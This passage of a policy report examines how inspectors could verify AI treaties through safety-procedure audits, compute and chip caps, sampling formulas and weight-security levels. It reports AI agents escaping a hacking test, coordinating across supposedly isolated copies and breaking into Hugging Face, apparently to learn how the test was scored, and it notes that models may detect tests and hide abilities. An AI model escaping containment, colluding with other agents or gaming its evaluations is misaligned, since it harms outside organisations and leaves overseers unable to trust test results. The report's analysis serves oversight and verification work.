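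| Match the tested model to the released one | Security engineers, evaluators | The servers that answer customers, again after every update | What other copies exist, and whether the tests measure the danger |

Even a perfect match covers only the copies the inspector knows about. The company could give the public the model that passed and use an untested one in its own offices. The rule would allow this, because the duty to test begins at release.

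### Following the rule and being safe

Suppose all four steps come out clean, and a month later somebody gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Either the developer secretly removed the safeguards or the safeguards were never good enough. The clean inspection makes secret removal much less likely, which helps a government decide whether to accuse its rival of cheating. It provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards were good enough, which is a question about the rule's validity.

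Developers are cautious about how much their safety work has achieved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of August, concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning roughly that a model has harmful aims in most situations and nobody has noticed. Four arguments support the conclusion. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the new ones each make such misalignment "unlikely." Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its examination of the training it actually used each make it only "somewhat unlikely."

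An inspector who reads records and re-runs training mostly checks the facts behind that argument about the real training processes. Even if she confirmed them all, she could report only "somewhat unlikely" to her government. The direct assessment carries more weight, but it depends on tests. Anthropic lists three limitations in the report: models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes, they may hide abilities, and changes may arrive suddenly as models grow. If pervasive misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe. All these grades are the company's own judgement.

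The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of governments, also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Scher and Thiergart similarly thought in 2024 that inspectors might solve the problems of security and of identifying the right model and still be unable to verify many of the properties that matter, because the science of evaluation was so young.

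Validity is easier to measure for misuse than for misalignment. Anthropic uses filters to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many holes as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, after a comparison with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. An inspector could check a goal like this because it has a date, a comparison and a written report, but so far Anthropic has assessed its own work. The success rate of attackers could also be used to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes. There is no such number for misalignment, and even in biology Anthropic has conceded that it is hard to establish how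 much danger its models pose in the first place.

Validity may also fall over time. Scher and Thiergart discuss training models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of serious research, but may be extremely hard for much more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that this work can keep up. If he is right, procedures are worth a lot, but less each year unless something slows the models' improvement.

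None of this evidence gives a figure for v, the share of the risk that a rule removes. But in the earlier example, v had to fall to about one per cent before procedures got no inspectors, and the evidence doesn't support a number that low. The company that has said the most on the subject thinks its training and testing reduce the danger a good deal, but it can't prove this.

### How companies have kept their promises

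No treaty inspector has checked a safety procedure at an AI company. The closest evidence is how companies have handled their voluntary promises.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including letting outsiders attack their models, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13. A zero on an indicator meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, they may have done better than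 their scores.

Of everything they had promised, companies showed the least evidence of weight security, scoring 17 per cent on average, with 11 companies at zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. But weight security is one of the alternatives to procedures, so anyone who argues from this record that procedures don't work has to explain why the record for weight security is worse.

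The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 were stricter. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. In February 2025, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reported a watchdog group's finding that some of the original 16 signatories had fallen short of their promises. By the end of that year, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, which matters for any deal that depends on China.

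*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem for an inspector is that the wording was often too vague to show whether a company had kept its commitments. Treaty drafters could fix that by writing "tests A, B and C, on the final weights, with the results filed before release" where a company wrote that it would assess risks as appropriate.

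A party that agrees to safety procedures could still change its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, used to include a promise to delay development that might be dangerous. With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic said it would no longer hold back a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports, with outside experts to review them.

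In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also credits the company with admitting the change in advance. The earlier versions, he adds, led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and the idea later became part of state laws in California and New York. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that companies do better with ambitious goals. In a follow-up post on the new text, thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

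The abandoned pledge looked more like a limit than a procedure, since it told the company not to build something, though critics of procedures might cite it as another failure. The reports and reviews, which are procedures, survived, perhaps because publishing a risk report doesn't make a company fall behind in a race the way a halt in building would. If governments face the same pressure, the rules they find easiest to agree on will also restrain them least.

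In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he wants legally enforceable standards for the whole industry, including mandatory audits, and evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee.

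The US government has so far preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as corporate self-policing. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and it creates no new law.

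On paper, the accord is close to the procedural inspection described above, with records, outside auditors and somebody responsible for repairs. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. Two auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts while both complying with the accord. The text of Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, includes an audit duty. SB 315 is a better model for a treaty than the accord because a company can't drop a legal duty by revising its own policy.

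### What the accidents of 2026 count for

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests.

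Both companies had safety frameworks and took them more seriously than most of the industry did, but the frameworks didn't prevent any of this. The case for procedures is weakened further because the harm happened during tests of models' hacking skill, which a safety agreement would require. A treaty that demanded more of these tests would have created more chances for them to go wrong. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If a model will attack other people's computers to learn how its test works, the test's results are hard to trust.

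The Anthropic cases also count in the other direction, because the tests were badly set up and an inspector can check for that. She could try to reach an outside address from a machine inside the test environment, which would take about an hour and require no access to the weights. Nobody can say whether an inspector would have thought of this in April 2026, but any inspector would now. The OpenAI case is less encouraging, because hundreds of cooperating agents may find a way out that an inspector with ordinary tools would miss. A passed isolation check would therefore have given false comfort.

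The sample rule at the start of this section would have missed both episodes, because it applies only when a company is about to release a model, and these models did their damage in the laboratory. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would extend risk assessments to models that companies use internally. That seems the right correction, though inspectors would then have to go wherever a company runs its strongest models instead of waiting for a product launch.

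If governments had set a low enough compute cap early enough, the models might not have been able to break into anything. But governments are more likely to accept a cap above the size of existing models, and that would have permitted every one of these tests.

### The case for inspecting procedures

Some dangers don't grow with the size of a training run. A few people with a modest number of chips can strip the safeguards from an existing model. A careless team can connect a test to the internet, or fail to report an accident that its competitors are about to repeat. Baker and colleagues accept that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. Power meters would probably miss such use, although security features inside the chips or taps on the traffic between them might catch it. Procedures at least apply to these cases. They work much better on honest but hurried developers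 than on those who mean to cheat, as the sample rule showed, but honest, hurried developers seem to have caused the accidents of 2026.

Inspection of procedures can also begin before anyone has built special equipment. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and looked for AI counterparts. Krawec rated a public database of news, company announcements and research papers as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on theirs. Voluntary reporting by developers, covering accidents, audits and the results of attacks on their own models, was rated medium for feasibility. Inventories of data centre hardware were rated low, since they require a central body with the power to demand them.

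These ratings partly reflect how little the easy tools require of anyone. A database of public announcements costs almost nothing, but it can't reveal what a company has decided to hide. Voluntary reports are similarly cheap and limited, and developers will tend to file them when the news is good. Cheap procedural checks are worth having early on, but they are poor evidence about a rival government that intends to deceive.

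Finding carelessness is still useful for more than preventing accidents. A company that can't say which version of its model was tested probably can't say who has copied the weights either. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests how much a determined search can turn up even at a company that was already trying. A state's refusal of a modest request, such as a look at some test records, is also informative. Nuclear inspectors can presume that something is wrong when a state doesn't cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might do the same.

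Some safety procedures take much more work to inspect than others, and negotiators can choose among them. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. To check a waiting period, an inspector needs two dates and a usage log. To check a rule on isolating tests, an inspector has to visit and try a few times to break out of the test environment. Matching fingerprints requires access to the servers, but the inspector doesn't have to judge the quality of the training. Re-running safety training requires the scarcest engineers in the field and still can't rule out a small secret change made afterwards. If inspector time is short, re-running is the first procedural check to cut, and the engineers it frees could check what the chips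 have been doing.

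## Inspecting compute: caps on chips and on training runs

Inspectors can count a state's chips much more easily than they can find out what those chips have been doing, so a cap on chips owned is easier to check than a cap on training runs. Compliance with a chip cap depends on how many chips the state has on a given day. A cap on training runs limits total computation, which builds up over weeks or months, perhaps across several buildings.

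*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum that a cloud company, which rents out computers, would do for each customer:

**operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

An inspector needs only the type and number of chips to check a chip cap. To check a cap on a training run, she also needs to know how long the chips ran, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they actually achieved), and which jobs belonged to the same run.

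The sample rule from the start of the report allows no run above 10^27 operations. If a developer trains one model for 200 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, whether the run is legal depends on utilisation. At 55 per cent the run uses 0.95 × 10^27 operations, which is legal, and at 60 per cent it uses 1.04 × 10^27, which isn't. An inspector who has counted every chip correctly still can't tell whether the developer broke the rule.

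The four subgoals of Baker and colleagues also show that a run cap takes more inspection than a chip cap. For a chip cap, inspectors have to count the chips at declared sites and look for hidden ones (2.B). For a run cap, they also have to show that the developer described its declared jobs accurately (1.A) and left no large job off the list (2.A).

A cap on chips is less precise than a cap on training runs. Most AI chips do work that nobody wants to forbid, and a state that keeps to its quota can still train a large model by running its chips for longer. But a chip cap also covers the computation that finished models use when they work for people, which a run cap does not cover. This difference matters a good deal for how long each cap stays useful.

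Existing laws use the size of a training run to decide who has to follow safety procedures. The EU AI Act requires safety tests for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 requires incident reports from developers who exceed 10^26 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Neither law forbids a larger run.

### What outsiders can see

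Both caps depend on AI chips being hard to make and large collections of them being hard to hide. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have a lot of fast "high-bandwidth" memory and circuits built for multiplying matrices. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. They add that China is building its own supply chain.

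Tracing the chips that are already in use is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch could identify the buildings that house only about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. It searched only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency would do better. Still, a cluster of 10,000 chips could be hard to find, because it is only one two-thousandth of the world's stock and the locations of millions of chips are unpublished.

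Larger data centres are easier to find. Satellites reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the field's usual unit for measuring computing capacity. These data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 chips are to find, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

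An inspector can also use a photograph or a power bill to estimate the most chips a site could be running. A site that draws 50 megawatts can't be running many more than 50,000 H100s. This upper bound is crude, but the owner can't change it by writing better paperwork, whereas nearly all the evidence inspectors read about safety procedures, described in the last section, came from the developer.

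### What an inspector can do on site

| Method | For a cap on chips owned | For a cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Find large sites and limit how many chips they can hold | Show that a site is busy, but not with what |
| Register of chips | Supplies the number to be checked | Supplies one of the four terms |
| On-site count | Confirms the number directly | Confirms which chips are there |
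| Monitoring of use | Hardly needed | Essential |

A register lists each chip's type, serial number and location. Inspectors can compare it with the makers' sales records, then visit a site to check that the listed chips are there. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that once factories report every new chip, the search for hidden ones matters mainly at the start of an agreement, because no new chips can disappear afterwards. Much of the work on a chip cap therefore falls in the first months, and inspectors could then move to something else.

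*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could cover some of the time between visits. The paper also notes that nobody can yet carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart.

Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, engineers would like chips to report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. That works only if nobody can extract the secret key that a chip signs its answers with, and current chips can't protect their keys against a determined state. An inspector with a list and a camera doesn't need the key. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of their work, estimates that visits of this kind could begin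 almost immediately. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has a reason to find verification feasible, though its researchers list plenty of difficulties.)

The argument is convincing for the chip cap. However, on-site inspection reduces the engineering needed by using more inspector time and diplomatic capacity, both of which are scarce. A government that might accept a sealed device on its chips could well refuse to let a rival's staff into its most sensitive buildings.

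Access helps much less with the run cap, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult to check. Re-running a sample of the declared work needs the same jointly trusted computer as re-running safety training. Inspectors could instead infer the work from power use or network traffic, but a determined state may be able to disguise it. This difficulty explains most of the apparent conflict with Harack and colleagues, who thought rules on data-centre computation would need about five years of preparation. Their estimate fits the run cap, but chip counting could start now.

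Access does allow two simple measures against forbidden runs. First, inspectors can restrict the cables between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for instance, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, though training methods that need less communication would weaken the restriction. Second, the owner can switch the chips off. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this wherever inspectors can't establish what the hardware is doing, and confirming that a machine is off takes much less skill than judging a training log.

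Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they add up each customer's operations and report the totals twice a year to the US export-control office or to approved auditors. A customer could rent from several companies at once, so the companies would have to pool their records. Reporting twice a year is also too slow for a treaty, since a three-month training run could finish before anyone filed a report.

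### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text for a compute cap is the one Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. Its strict limits are meant to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and the United States and China would lead the effort.

| Item | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |
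| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Reported in advance, with code and data, and approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run below 10^22 | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored sites |
| Register of such clusters | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
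| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in any one country |

The upper limit is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows what size of training run becomes dangerous, and because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since it made its signatories scrap warships they already had.

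The cluster limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, follows from the limits on training runs. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24, which is impractically long for an unmonitored cluster. Clusters near the limit are also far too small for satellites to detect. Scher and colleagues expect the limit to be hard to enforce, and would rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers to find the smaller clusters.

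The band between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would strain an inspectorate that is short of people, because a week's work there on half a million dollars' worth of chips would require written approval from two governments. Suppose, for illustration, that the world starts 5,000 such runs a year and that each takes two inspectors two days. That is 20,000 person-days, more than the 14,000 days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Most of this effort would go on reading code and data and comparing the methods with an approved list, so inspectors under a treaty built around a compute cap would spend much of their time checking procedures.

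The draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection must also approve the inspectors, so the inspected state could reject experienced ones, as Iran did with IAEA staff. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by keeping each power's own intelligence agencies at work, but the draft as written is weakest against the two states it mainly concerns.

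### How many chips to sample

Random sampling would spare inspectors from examining every chip in a large country, which would be impossible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after an earlier language model, describes a system that uses such sampling. Each AI chip would, at random moments, save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce training records that account for each fingerprint, and one from a forbidden run would be enough to prove a violation.

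The calculation is the one for re-running safety training, with f now the share of chip records in which a violation left traces. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one trace, inspectors need

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)**

If the violation shows up in 1 per cent of the records, n is 299, and if it shows up in 0.1 per cent, n is 2,995. The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, so n is the same for a state with 50,000 chips as for one with five million, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a bigger country.

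Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about 25 a week over 40 working weeks. At that rate, checking 299 sampled chips would take about 12 inspector-weeks, and checking 2,995 would take about 120. An inspectorate with 100 inspector-weeks available could finish only the smaller sample.

A treaty, however, forbids runs above a certain size, and a run of a given size occupies a smaller share of a bigger fleet. Shavit writes the share as

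**f = H / (a × T × C)**

where H is the number of operations in the forbidden run, a is what one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the state owns. If C doubles, f halves and the number of samples roughly doubles. There is a small correction for chips that took part but hadn't yet saved a fingerprint. A chip that saves one every ten days on average will have at least one after 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent.

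These are his results for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming chips as fast as the H100.

| Operations in the forbidden run | Samples a year, 100,000 chips | Samples a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Catching small training runs takes far more inspectors than catching large ones. For a worldwide fleet of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 samples a year and therefore 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, enforcing a ban at 10^24 operations would take about 2,300 inspectors. This may be why the MIRI draft calls for chips to be kept at monitored sites and watched continuously instead of sampled.

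A cheat gains little by spreading a training run over more time and fewer chips. Each chip is less likely to be in any one sample but faces more rounds of sampling, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. He guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the cap, because a fingerprint from the legal part of a run is not evidence of a violation. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the cap used for inspections at half the real limit.

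Sampling works better here than for safety training, where a developer could cheat outside the declared segments. Every operation in a forbidden run has to happen on some chip, so if the register is complete and the chips log accurately, the logs that inspectors sample from will contain traces of the run.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Many chips already sold lack the security features needed for trustworthy logging, and governments may not be able to find all of them. Chips also do scientific work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish it from AI training, so he would exempt some chips until someone found one. Governments can start counting chips without any of this, but the low sampling figures apply to a system that has not yet been built.

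### What a fixed cap is worth after two years

Even if every state complies with a cap on training runs, the cap must still be a valid limit on danger. Like Scher and Thiergart, Scher and colleagues use the number of training operations as a proxy for danger, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms and data produce the same capability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows g^t times as much effective compute after t years. After two years, that is nine times as much if g is 3, the figure the MIRI draft uses, and 36 times as much if g is 6.

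In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, the effective compute from a fixed amount of computation grows about 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, a fixed cap would allow between about three and 28 times its original effective compute. The estimate covers the main phase of training language models up to 2023 and leaves out improvements that developers make after that phase.

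If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the largest training run the MIRI draft allows, 10^24 operations, would match the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3 after about a year. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. A legal run would match GPT-5 in just under four years, or in less than two and a half if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

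These projections assume that research continues as before. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms to keep software gains from weakening the cap. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumes that software would then improve by about 50 per cent a year, which multiplies effective compute by only 2.25 over two years. The cap would keep working much longer, but only as long as somebody enforces the research restrictions.

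That enforcement looks a lot like the inspection of safety procedures. The draft proposes interviews with researchers and auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. Scher would also have inspectors review training on monitored chips for new methods. These reviews can't stop researchers from developing an algorithm at a small secret site, but they can keep them from using it on the big clusters, which inspectors very likely know about. All of this takes machine-learning engineers who can recognise an unfamiliar technique, and inspecting safety procedures takes the same people. If a government moved all of them from procedures to counting chips, it could enforce its cap well, but the cap would limit capabilities less each year as algorithms improved.

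### Computation that the cap misses

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it. A cap on training runs doesn't limit this, but a cap on chips does, because chips used to answer questions count towards the quota. The chip cap is therefore more durable in this respect, though it is cruder.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to which model is stronger. Epoch found that the more capable GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A cap set between the two would have banned only the weaker one. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, and one pair of models doesn't overturn the general pattern that bigger runs produce better models. Still, a treaty's compute cap may be set at the wrong level by the time somebody has to enforce it.

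Training spread over many small sites is another problem. Rahman calculates that such runs could exceed every cap drafted so far without any one site being large enough to have to register. His calculation extrapolates far beyond published experiments. The largest published run of the main type he considers used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the MIRI limit, and the efficiency figures come from much smaller models than the ones he projects. He is confident that distributed runs could cross the proposed thresholds, but much less sure of the details beyond 10^26 operations.

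His remedies are mostly familiar: chip registers, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. He also wants registration rules to count the chips' memory as well as their speed, as the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster does. Spreading out a run wastes computation and so requires more chips in total, which makes a thorough register more useful. Satellites would help little. If this kind of training becomes practical, the physical visibility that makes compute attractive to inspectors will matter less, and they will have to depend more on records and on people willing to talk.

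### Lowering the cap, or using it as an alarm

The usual response to erosion is to lower the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this to make up for better algorithms. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either great power could therefore keep the old threshold by withholding its consent, even as better algorithms made it less effective. If the limit instead fell automatically and stopping the fall required consensus, a government that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade the others.

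A falling limit also requires more inspectors. If the cap drops to a third of its previous level each year while the world's chip fleet stays the same size, the number needed rises from Shavit's 232 to about 700 after one year and 2,100 after two. Hidden sites become harder to find too. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this part of enforcement will fail first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones will stay feasible for longer.

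A rough calculation shows how long dangerous training runs might stay large enough to detect. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 chips today. If efficiency triples every year, the same run will need 10,000 chips in roughly two years, which is about the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. In a little over four years it will need 1,000, where even MIRI is unsure. If efficiency improves by 50 per cent a year instead, reaching those levels will take nearly six years and more than 11. The starting figure is invented, and a different one would change these times, but the rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than the number of inspectors.

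The other reply is that a cap can still give useful warning after it has stopped being a good limit. This is partly why the MIRI draft monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Inspectors who see every run in this range and can test the resulting models will notice if small runs start to produce unexpectedly strong ones, and the authority can then adjust its limits. Without a compute threshold, inspectors would not know which of the world's many training runs to examine.

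Using a compute threshold as an alarm is less demanding than using it as a ban. A government that would never accept a ban at 10^24 might agree to report runs above 10^26. Inspectors could check the reports against the register and the power data, and could easily challenge a report that left out a very large run. But an alarm only gives warning of gradual change. If efficiency triples every year, Scher and colleagues expect plenty of signs that the agreement is becoming unstable. A sudden invention on the scale of the transformer might give almost no warning, and by the time inspectors had tested the first surprising model, its weights might already be on other computers.

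## Inspecting the security of model weights

A model that passes every test and stays under every cap can still end up with a criminal gang if somebody copies its weights. These files of numbers take up terabytes for the largest models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, and may be able to work it out from the weights.

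A developer's filters, account bans and misuse monitoring run on its own servers, so a stolen copy of the model works without them, and the thief can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

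### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND's researchers built from interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They defined a security level (SL) for each kind of attacker.

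| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, or strong groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
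| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The same few states, when they make one target a priority |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. From SL2 upwards, weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker may be an insider, so it reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying the weights difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

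RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but much less about what states can do, so the higher security levels rest on less certain judgements than the lower ones. RAND also calls it "challenging and even controversial" to decide which real systems meet which level, and says its lists are not a compliance regime. A treaty that simply demanded SL4 would therefore lead to disputes from the first inspection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a successor to *Securing AI Model Weights* for the top level, could give inspectors firmer criteria. But its references include US intelligence rules for rooms that hold secrets and National Security Agency documents on shielding, so Chinese negotiators may well want a different text.

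### What developers have reached

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put every company below SL3, meaning none could be expected to keep out a capable criminal gang or a dishonest employee. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart points out that companies don't publish their levels. She adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, which would put a company below even SL2.

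Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels. It says the third level, ASL-3, has applied to its strongest models since May 2025. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Stelling and colleagues quote the attackers it covers: criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. They gave Anthropic 10 per cent on setting a measurable threshold for containment, because its policy indicates only vaguely how much to spend. An inspector could use that policy to check Anthropic's security budget, but not whether its security achieves a required result.

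rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, gives the limits of the claim. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws, and it says no other frontier developer does either. This comes out somewhere near SL3, minus the cleverest insiders, and well short of SL4. Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It has blacked out the caveats on six of them without saying which six.

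The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

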